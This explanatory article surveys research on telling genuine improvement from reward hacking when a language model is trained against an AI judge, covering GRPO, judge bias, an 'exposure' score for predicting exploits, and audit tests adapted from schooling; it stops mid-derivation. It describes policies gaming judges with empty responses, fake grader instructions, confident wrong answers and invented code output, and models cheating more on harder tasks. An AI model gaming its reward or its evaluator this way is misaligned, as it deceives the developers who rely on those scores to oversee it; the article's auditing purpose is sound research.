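# How to tell whether a policy trained against an AI judge is improving or exploiting the judge

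## What a rising judge score can mean

Most large language models go through reinforcement learning late in their training. The model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a short program that compares a final number with an answer key or runs the code against tests. Medical advice and creative writing have no answer key, so developers often use a second language model, the *training judge*, to score the answers. The model being trained is the *policy*, and a copy saved at one training step is a *checkpoint*.

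Judges make mistakes, and the training algorithm uses only the judge's scores. A policy can therefore earn higher scores by writing better answers or by writing more of the answers that the judge overrates. A gain that comes from the judge's errors is called *exploitation*, or reward hacking. Improvement and exploitation both raise the judge score, so developers can't tell them apart from the score chart they watch during a run.

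### How a policy trains against a judge

Much of the research on exploitation uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses, and the judge scores every one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score $\bar{r}$ from each response's score $r_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

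Training makes responses with a positive result, or *advantage*, more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy then samples a new batch. Because these *on-policy* responses always come from the current policy, their mix changes during training.

Even in a small experiment, the judge evaluates many responses. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a policy for 300 steps, using 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The judge supplied the only reward and gave 76,800 verdicts in one run.

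If a judge is equally lenient on all eight responses to a prompt, subtracting the group's mean score removes the leniency. Training can only pick up differences within a group, such as when one response has a property that the judge overrates and the others lack it. The formula also gives an accepted response a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are accepted. In the version that Lyu and colleagues use, the only accepted response in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.5, whereas each accepted response gets about 0.35 when the judge accepts seven. The policy gets the full push towards a lone accepted response even if that response is wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

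Many judges score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which each criterion has a weight, the judge answers yes or no for each, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria on which the response does well.

### One score, two unknowns

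Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

$$J(x,y) = Q(x,y) + B(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Q$ is the response's true quality, the score it deserves. The bias $B$ is the repeatable part of the judge's error, the credit that a response of that kind gains or loses every time. The noise $\varepsilon$ varies from one scoring to the next and roughly averages out over many responses.

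An invented run shows what the sum permits. Developers save the policy at step 0 and at step 400 and have both checkpoints answer the same 300 prompts. The training judge passes 150 of the early responses and 240 of the late ones, so its pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.80. With the noise averaged away, what remains is

$$0.30 = \Delta Q + \Delta B$$

A 0.30 rise in the judge's score is the sum of the change in quality and the change in the judge's bias. Quality may have risen by 0.30 while bias stayed the same, or fallen by 0.10 while bias grew by 0.40. Scoring more prompts would reduce the noise but would not show which of these happened.

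A second measurement helps if it is an *independent measure*, meaning evidence of quality that the policy did not train on and that does not share the training judge's errors. Suppose that, by such a measure, 150 of 300 responses pass at step 0 and 180 of 300 pass at step 400, so the pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Taken at face value, these results imply that 0.10 of the judge's 0.30 rise comes from quality and 0.20 from bias. Sampling error still matters at this sample size. If the two sets of responses are treated as separate random samples, the 95% interval for the 0.10 runs from about 0.02 to 0.18.

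The counts also give a lower bound on the judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of deficient responses that it accepts. At step 400 the judge passed 240 responses, of which at most 180 were good, so it passed at least 60 of the 120 deficient ones, a false-positive rate of at least 0.50. The counts at step 0 give no lower bound above zero, since a judge that made no errors would also have passed 150 responses.

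Wang and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when bias grows while true quality stays flat or falls. The invented run does not meet that definition, because its quality rose. A broader definition counts any gain from judge error as exploitation, which covers 0.20 of the rise but not the other 0.10. The broader definition suits an audit better, since real runs often combine quality gains with gains from judge error.

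### Where a rise can come from

A rising judge score can mean that the policy's answers are improving, even if the judge is flawed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. They used an answer key only to measure accuracy. The policy started slightly below the 67% accuracy that the judge reached when it tried the problems itself. Under plain judge-based training, the policy's accuracy peaked at about 73%, then declined while its reward kept rising.

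The accuracy of a policy's sampled answers can truly rise even when the policy has hardly learned to solve anything new. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics problems in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The accuracy of the responses sampled during training rose in 11 of them. But when each policy gave its single most likely answer to held-out problems, no pairing gained more than 0.04 on average. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked, the random samples had mostly concentrated on answers that the policy already favoured.

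A judge's score can rise because the policy learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. In the same experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge. The judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while their accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The accepted errors may not look like cheating. In one response that a stronger judge passed, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

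One check is to score the policy with a different judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), a gain of 0.039 under the training judge was only 0.023 under a second judge. The difference may come from the training judge's own error, or from chance, since the second judge graded newly sampled responses to only 81 prompts.

**Errors that judges share.** A new judge can expose only the errors it does not share with the original judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges that reason before they score. The policies earned high scores from a stronger, gold-standard model and from a public benchmark's separate judge with responses that deceived all of them. Judges often share errors even when no policy is trained against them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine members of a panel were wrong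 on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a bank of ten judges is equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family or prompt style does not eliminate the shared errors. In the invented run, a second AI judge with the same blind spots might also report 0.80, which would look like confirmation.

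**The judge may have changed.** Scores can then rise even if the responses are no better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared model versions as essay graders and found that all five version changes shifted *severity*, how strictly a rater scores work of equal quality, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1000. Rewording the scoring prompt can also shift scores, and *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a deliberately harsher prompt to simulate a silent change in scoring policy. Some training methods change the judge deliberately. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's newer responses, so scores from different rounds come from different versions of the reward model.

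Apart from these four causes, the rubric itself may be at fault. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers, because the rubric omits something that matters. If the criteria ask whether a medical answer mentions this symptom and that treatment, and none penalises a false statement, then a longer answer with more claims will collect more credit. Mahmoud and colleagues found a pattern of this sort under a strong training judge: judges who had the rubric preferred the trained checkpoint, and judges who did not have it preferred the original model. In the notation above, the bias splits into two gaps:

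$$B = (\text{correct rubric score} - Q) + (\text{judge's expected score} - \text{correct rubric score})$$

A better judge can close only the gap between the judge and the rubric.

### The same problem in examinations

Examination boards have had to separate these causes for decades with human markers. *Measuring Change over Time with a Rasch Rating Scale Model* (1997) explains that when someone takes the same questionnaire twice, the difference in results may come from the person or from some other part of the measurement, such as how people read the items. It proposes anchoring some parts of the measurement so that both occasions share one frame of reference.

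*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies this vocabulary to language models, which may be examinees in one study and raters in another. The terms apply to a policy in training as follows.

| Testing term | In an essay examination | In judge-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | One candidate's essay | One response to one prompt |
| Item | One scoring criterion | One rubric criterion |
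| Rater | A human marker | The training judge, or any other judge |
| Severity | Strictness towards essays of equal quality | Strictness towards responses of equal quality |
| Group | Candidates with the same first language | All responses from one checkpoint |
| Occasion | A day of marking | A training step at which the judge scored |

A checkpoint appears in the table twice because its role depends on the question. To check whether one criterion has become too easy for late responses, an auditor treats checkpoints as groups and compares early and late responses of equal quality. If their scores on that criterion differ, testers call the difference *differential item functioning*. To check whether the judge has changed, the auditor treats checkpoints as occasions. The many-facet Rasch model, which splits ratings into response quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty, uses the same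 roles.

### A frozen judge can still go wrong

Myford's *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* analysed the scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam and found ordinary rater drift, with some raters' accuracy changing as the work went on. The candidates had finished writing before scoring began, so the raters' scores could not affect the essays still to be marked. In reinforcement learning, however, the judge's verdicts on earlier batches shape each new batch of responses, and exploitation depends on this feedback.

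A little algebra separates the two situations. Sort responses into types, let $p_t(y)$ be the share of type $y$ at step $t$, and let $b_t(y)$ be the judge's bias on that type. The change in average bias over the run is then

$$\Delta B = \sum_y \big(p_{400}(y) - p_0(y)\big)\, b_0(y) \;+\; \sum_y p_{400}(y)\,\big(b_{400}(y) - b_0(y)\big)$$

Rater drift is the sum on the right, where the judge treats the same type of response differently. If the judge is frozen, that sum is zero. The sum on the left can still be large, because the policy has shifted toward types of response that the judge often gets wrong. Suppose a frozen judge accepts 10% of wrong answers that trail off and 80% of wrong answers that end with a confident check of the result. If 20% of the wrong answers end with a confident check, the judge's false-positive rate is 24%. If that share rises to 90%, the false-positive rate rises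 to 73%.

A judge can become less reliable during training even if the judge itself never changes. Wang kept the judge and its acceptance threshold fixed, and the false-positive rate of a 3-billion-parameter judge rose from 0.27 at the start to 0.86 in steps 101 to 150. For a 7-billion-parameter judge with the same policy, it rose from 0.16 to 0.47. Kenton and colleagues also never updated their judge, and the correlation between its verdicts and the answer key fell steadily. Re-scoring a fixed set of old responses would not have revealed these changes, because a frozen judge gives the same responses the same scores, apart from noise.

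Training against a judge can teach a policy to exploit it, but it doesn't always. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge-based reward on other models' answers, froze it, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But a judge's good record on a static test is weak assurance that a new run will go the same way. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its reliability during training.

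### Comparing a proxy with a gold score

Plotting a second score beside the training score goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studied reward models, networks that learn from pairwise comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then trained a policy against a proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and worked out how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons used to train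 the proxy.

In those experiments the gold score was correct by definition. An auditor's second measure has errors of its own, and how much they matter depends on how the two scores diverge during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a policy on medical rubrics and graded it with both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. They argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would shift all its scores by the same amount, so it could not make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. This is true of a fixed bias, but as they concede, the stronger judge's errors could change along with the policy.

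The invented run is harder to interpret because both of its measures went up. If the independent measure failed a third of the good responses and passed a third of the deficient ones, at random, it would report a true rise in quality from 0.50 to 0.80 as a rise from 0.50 to 0.60, exactly as in the example. The 0.20 gap would then come entirely from the independent measure's errors, not the training judge's. Random errors of that size shrink a rise but cannot turn it into a fall. A judge score that rises while the independent measure falls is therefore much stronger evidence of exploitation than two rises of different size. When both rise, the interpretation depends on how accurate the independent measure is.

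## Predicting before training which judge errors a policy will exploit

Developers can test a judge before using it as a reward by submitting responses that deserve no credit and counting how many it accepts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases for opening a solution, which the judge kept accepting. They then tried ten responses without content, such as punctuation marks and opening phrases, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. The judge from the collapsed run, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 67% of them on average, although it agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. GPT-4o accepted 15%, and the highest acceptance rate for any combination of judge, response and question set was 95%. Larger judges were not reliably safer.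 In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models accepted fewer responses without content than the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models.

A list of inputs that fool a judge does not show which of them a policy will find. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small judge to check mathematics more accurately, then trained one policy with the original judge and another with the fine-tuned one, each as a backup to a rule-based checker. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward diverged from a stronger model's scores after about 450 steps, because the policy had begun to submit single symbols and gibberish. There was no such divergence with the original judge. Yet when the researchers tested the judges with 13 kinds of deceptive response on 471 problems, the original accepted bare symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned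 judge. They guess that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's errors.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) controlled the errors directly by training models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write mock code with invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% with a correct checker. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word trained normally. The models whose accuracy had collapsed trained almost normally when the checker accepted the word only half the time. The outcome also depended on how often the word appeared at the start of training and whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

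The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much damage it did. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers close to the right one, either both above and below it or on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, because it pushed the policy steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

### Exposure

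GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call *exposure*. For a pattern $f$,

$$E_f = N \times \hat{p}_f \times \text{FPR}_f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat{p}_f$ is the pattern's *propensity* (the share of the starting policy's responses that show it), and $\text{FPR}_f$ is the judge's false-positive rate on it. Exposure is the number of rewarded responses of that kind to expect per step when training begins.

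Suppose the developers of the invented run sample 4,000 responses at step 0 and find 80 that merely assert, on some claimed authority, that the answer is correct. The propensity is 2%. They submit the same assertion as the answer to several hundred problems, and the judge accepts it on 61% of them. With 256 responses per step,

$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1$$

Suppose the judge accepts a second pattern 90% of the time, but the policy writes it in only 0.4% of its responses. The second pattern's exposure is about 0.9. A static probe would rank it as the worse flaw, but at the start of training the policy will earn more than three times as many rewards per step from the first pattern.

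Sampling 4,000 responses takes little compute, as it is about 5% of the number sampled in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. If a pattern appears in none of them, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, and its exposure is at most 0.19 even if the judge always accepts it. The judge needs to be tested on the exact text the policy writes, because the acceptance rate for a single string differed from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

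### A test with seeded patterns

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with integer answers. They used 14 families of empty response from the earlier probes, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims of correctness and fake instructions to the grader. The policy produced these unprompted in only 19 of its 174,760 responses, so exposure is below 0.03 even for a judge that accepts all 14 families.

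They therefore raised the policy's propensity to write each pattern before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that every pattern had each percentage once. This broke any natural link between how often the policy writes a pattern and how often the judge accepts it.

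In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy exploited at least one pattern, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers was at least five percentage points above the starting level at two evaluations in a row. Four judges were used in six runs each, covering hard and easy problems with all three starting policies. Three more judges, held back to test whether the results would carry over, were used in three runs each on hard problems. The other three runs were controls with no seeded patterns.

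| Score computed before training | AUROC, 24 runs with the four core judges | Top-ranked pattern was exploited first: 12 main runs | 4 masked runs | 6 low-share runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge's static accuracy | 0.379 | cannot rank patterns | cannot rank patterns | cannot rank patterns |

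AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. The false-positive rate alone has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure, probably because it easily rules out the many patterns a judge never accepts. It does much worse at predicting which of the accepted patterns the policy will exploit, and that is what an auditor needs to know.

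The figure for static accuracy (the judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers) is below 0.5 because the policies exploited the more accurate judges somewhat more often. With only four judges, this is weak evidence against using accuracy as a guide. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was roughly related to the outcome in Yan and colleagues' experiments, where judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than it started and judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. All four of Lyu and colleagues' core judges were above 92%.

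Exposure also explains the puzzle left by Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues used the same two judges with identical starting policies, so policy strength could not explain a difference between the judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, while the original accepted one on 13%. With the original judge, a pattern's exposure reached the level at which exploitation occurred elsewhere only in the one run where the policy exploited that judge.

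The 12 successes are not 12 independent tests, because those runs began from just three starting policies. Seeded text also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a real data set is likely to contain. Lyu and colleagues addressed both problems with six more runs. Each run began from its own starting policy, and the two patterns seeded in it made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one pattern, while either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted it would exploit the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

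Contamination near this level can happen by accident. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from a stronger model and kept those that passed the tests, but about 1.2% of the solutions they kept had passed by cheating. Fine-tuning on this data made some models cheat heavily in later reinforcement learning, though others, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, hardly cheated. With a larger share of cheating examples in a data set of the same size, cheating generally began earlier. In Lyu and colleagues' own test of dose, exploitation became more common with each increase, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

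**Blocking a known pattern.** Developers who find a flaw will probably patch it, so Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern always rejected by rule, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. When they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run, the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

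### How much exposure is enough

In the main runs, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 1.92. Of the 21 runs with seeded patterns and hard problems, 13 had a pattern at or above that level. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. The worked example has an exposure of 3.1, well above that level.

Exposure also gave a rough date. Lyu and colleagues fitted the step $t$ at which the first exploitation began as

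$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln E$$

so that doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. For an exposure of 3.1 the formula gives about step 87, with a 90% range from about 47 to 163. Two of the low-share runs had almost the same propensity and false-positive rate as the example, and exploitation began there at steps 60 and 50. All six low-share runs fell inside their predicted ranges, but all came earlier than the central estimate.

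The 1.92 figure can't be assumed to hold in other set-ups. Prime Intellect, a company that sells training infrastructure, ran a set of small experiments, reported in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), in which a 1-billion-parameter model got a hidden reward for using a particular word in a story. One word appeared in 0.31% of stories at the start. With 128 responses per step, that is an exposure of only 0.4, but half the stories contained the word after 45 steps. The learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, which may explain much of the difference. A word that started at 0.16% was still spreading when the run ended at step 100, and Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

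Exposure is better suited to ranking patterns within one planned run than to comparing different training plans. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and found that a policy which cheated more at the start did not always reach widespread cheating sooner. The order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate all affected when widespread cheating began. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the median onset for a larger model under eight new training plans. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they estimated the median from five real runs of each plan.

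### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, no patterns were exploited, even those with exposures as high as 9.4.

The likely reason is that GRPO rewards an accepted response more strongly when the judge accepts few others in its group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses, each accepted one gets an advantage of

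$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted the empty patterns equally often on both, but on easy problems they also accepted honest answers.

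A pattern that the judge sometimes rejects also earns negative advantages. Averaging over acceptances and rejections, and leaving out a constant, the expected advantage of each attempt is

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

An exploit becomes more common during training only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's typical response. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this advantage in acceptance by propensity, with $q$ measured on the starting policy. The resulting score separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did (AUROC 0.993).

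In the invented run, the judge passed half of the step-0 responses, so the pattern with a 61% false-positive rate has an expected advantage of 0.22 per attempt. With the same exposure of 3.1, the expected advantage is 0.98 on prompts where the judge passes only 21% of responses. An average pass rate of 50% may include many such prompts, so the developers should calculate the score separately for hard and easy prompts.

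Harder tasks may also make a policy more likely to try to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played puzzles that offered ways to cheat, and most of them cheated more as the puzzles became harder. The models were not being trained at the time, so the result doesn't show whether training would reinforce the cheating.

Under some kinds of reward, a policy can learn to exploit the judge even on easy prompts. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden word earned a bonus on top of the task score. The word spread fastest when the task was nearly impossible (38 steps to reach half of the responses), but it also spread faster when the task was trivial (47 and 51 steps) than when the policy could still improve at it (58 and 77). If the reward is a single yes-or-no verdict, cheating on an easy problem adds nothing because an honest answer already earns full reward, whereas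 a bonus gives the higher reward to whichever of two equally good answers contains the word. Rubric scores that add up credit for separate criteria look more like the bonus, so an auditor should not assume that easy prompts are harmless under them.

### What the prediction misses

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In four of the low-share runs, the winning pattern had the lower false-positive rate of the two. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced the winner by step 300, despite a starting exposure of just 0.89 to 1.46. Once the winner fills most of a group, $q$ approaches the winner's acceptance rate and the winner's expected advantage falls towards zero. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then become more common, provided the policy still writes it. A pattern with low exposure before training can therefore still be exploited later in the run.

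There is also no good way yet to measure how likely a policy is to produce very rare patterns. The research group EleutherAI has tried fine-tuning a copy of the policy on exploits, then prompting the original with the copy's reasoning to elicit them. It used a statistical correction to account for the prompting, but the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude early in training.

All of Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one small policy, seeded patterns and mathematics with checkable answers. The list of patterns may be the most restrictive of these limits. Their detectors excluded any response with real mathematical work in it, so a sound-looking solution with a wrong total, like the one from Wang's policy, would not have counted as a pattern.

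## Choosing a measure of quality that is independent of the judge

An auditor needs a measure that checks the total in order to catch a tidy solution with a wrong one. The main candidates are an answer key that the policy never trains on, judges from other model families, a judge that must work out its own answer before marking the policy's, and expert human raters. These differ in cost and in the tasks they suit, but any of them is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the training judge. Education researchers were comparing measures for the same reason by 1991.

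### Audit tests in schools

When a school's standing depends on one test, its teachers have a reason to prepare students for that test rather than for the subject. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) calls the result *score inflation*, a rise in scores beyond what better mastery of the subject would warrant. One of its examples is from a preparation book for a Massachusetts exam. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually had whole-number answers, so the book told students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. Following this advice raises a student's exam score without making the student better at solving problems with other triangles.

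Researchers usually look for inflation with an *audit test*, a second test of the same subject that carries few or no consequences. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that had replaced its official test after 1986. Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test was introduced, but had recovered by 1990. When the researchers gave the old test again that year, the median school scored about four months of schooling lower on it than in 1986. Among the roughly 750 students who took both tests, the median student in mathematics was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and the 51st on the old one. The difference in reading was much smaller.

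The gap could also arise because students don't try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the official test with nothing at stake. The median mathematics student scored at the 78th percentile on both versions, so a lack of effort probably explains little of the 16-point gap. An auditor can run a similar control by having the training judge score responses to fresh prompts. If the pass rate on those prompts stays high under the judge but not under the independent measure, unfamiliar prompts aren't the cause of the gap.

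*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains instead of levels. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on Texas's own test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no stakes for schools, they rose by only 0.13 to 0.15. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that scores would be expected to rise faster on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a general one. If so, part of the difference is real learning that NAEP doesn't measure.

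An answer key checks only the final answer, while a judge may also reward a clear explanation. If the policy learns to explain itself better, the judge's score will rise but accuracy against the key won't, even though the policy hasn't exploited the judge. An auditor should therefore ask the judge for a separate verdict on correctness and compare that verdict with the key.

American state tests still show larger gains than NAEP. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, put the average difference at about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. The state trends were still informative, with an estimated correlation of between 0.74 and 0.83 with the NAEP trends. Even an unbiased measure can mislead if the sample is too small. More than half of the variation in NAEP's measured two-year trends was sampling error (their reliability was 0.45).

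### Hidden answer keys

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a hidden answer key to measure how far a judge's score can drift from actual accuracy. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the key. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and deliberately kept accuracy low by making it answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In a control experiment, Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflated pass rate came from the judge's reward and not from the training algorithm.

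How large can such a gap get? Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, TPR the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR its false-positive rate. The judge's pass rate is

$$p = a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \;\le\; 1-a$$

Any judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the gap between judged and true accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Training can bring the gap most of the way to this limit. In Zhou's experiments, the gap reached 0.74 when accuracy was 0.20 and the limit was therefore 0.80. When the same model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.84, which lowered the limit to 0.16, and the gap was 0.09.

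If the independent measure is right, accuracy at step 400 of the invented run is 0.60. The gap can then be at most 0.40, and the actual gap is 0.20. Prompts that the policy mostly gets wrong leave the most room for exploitation, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that their policies exploited judges only on hard problems. An auditor should include plenty of these prompts in the sample.

Applying an existing answer key takes almost no compute, so the auditor can score every response at every checkpoint. A program compares only the final answers with the key, so persuasive writing doesn't affect the score. But the program will pass correct answers reached by faulty reasoning and fail correct answers it can't parse. In one of Zhou's tests on competition mathematics, the program couldn't parse 31.9% of the final answers. When that many answers can't be parsed, a policy could look more accurate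 just by learning to format its answers, so the auditor should count unparsed answers separately.

Many training sets contain some prompts with answer keys and many without. Developers can let the judge score the keyed prompts like the rest and reserve the keys for the audit. Koretz and Béguin proposed a similar method for schools, which was to put audit questions inside the official exam, because suitable separate audit tests are often unavailable or cover different content. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports on the first three trials, in which the audit questions worked as expected in many cases. *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains* (Koretz and McCaffrey, 2005) had already explored differential item functioning as a way to check gains.

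However, good results on prompts with answer keys don't show that the policy is improving on other prompts. A policy might answer mathematics questions honestly and still exploit the judge on medical advice. An answer key also becomes a less independent measure if developers use it to pick the best of fifty checkpoints, because the highest of fifty noisy scores is partly luck.

### Judges from other model families

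When there is no answer key, the cheapest substitute is another AI judge. Zhou had several other judges re-score the same answers, which came from before and after training in one of the three runs. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. The last column, calculated from Zhou's figures, gives the pass rate an auditor using that judge would have seen.

| Measure | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Pass rate reported, before → after |
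|---|---|---|
| Training judge (Qwen3-4B) | 0.65 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
| Larger judge, same family (Qwen3-14B) | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.80 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| Strict panel: Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B solving the problem without seeing the answer | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
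| Hidden key | none, by definition | 0.21 → 0.20 |

The policy had not improved, but Gemma's pass rate rose from 81% to 93%, and an auditor who chose Gemma would have taken that as confirmation of improvement. Llama's pass rate hardly rose, but by the end Llama barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, accepting 65% of the correct and 57% of the wrong. The strict panel did no better, accepting 64% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. This was the mildest of the three runs. Across all three, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

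Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of wrong answers look right to every judge, and each judge also accepts a random 10% of the other wrong answers. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 0.46. If three such judges erred independently, a panel that accepts an answer only when all three do would accept about 10% of wrong answers. But the panel's false-positive rate is just above 0.40, because all three judges accept the same convincing 40%, and adding more judges of the same sort can't bring it below 0.40. If training raises the convincing share to 80%, the panel's false-positive rate rises to about 0.80.

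Zhou states the general version. Let $s$ be how plausible a wrong answer looks and $q_i(s)$ the chance that judge $i$ accepts it. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, and the judges err independently apart from that, then

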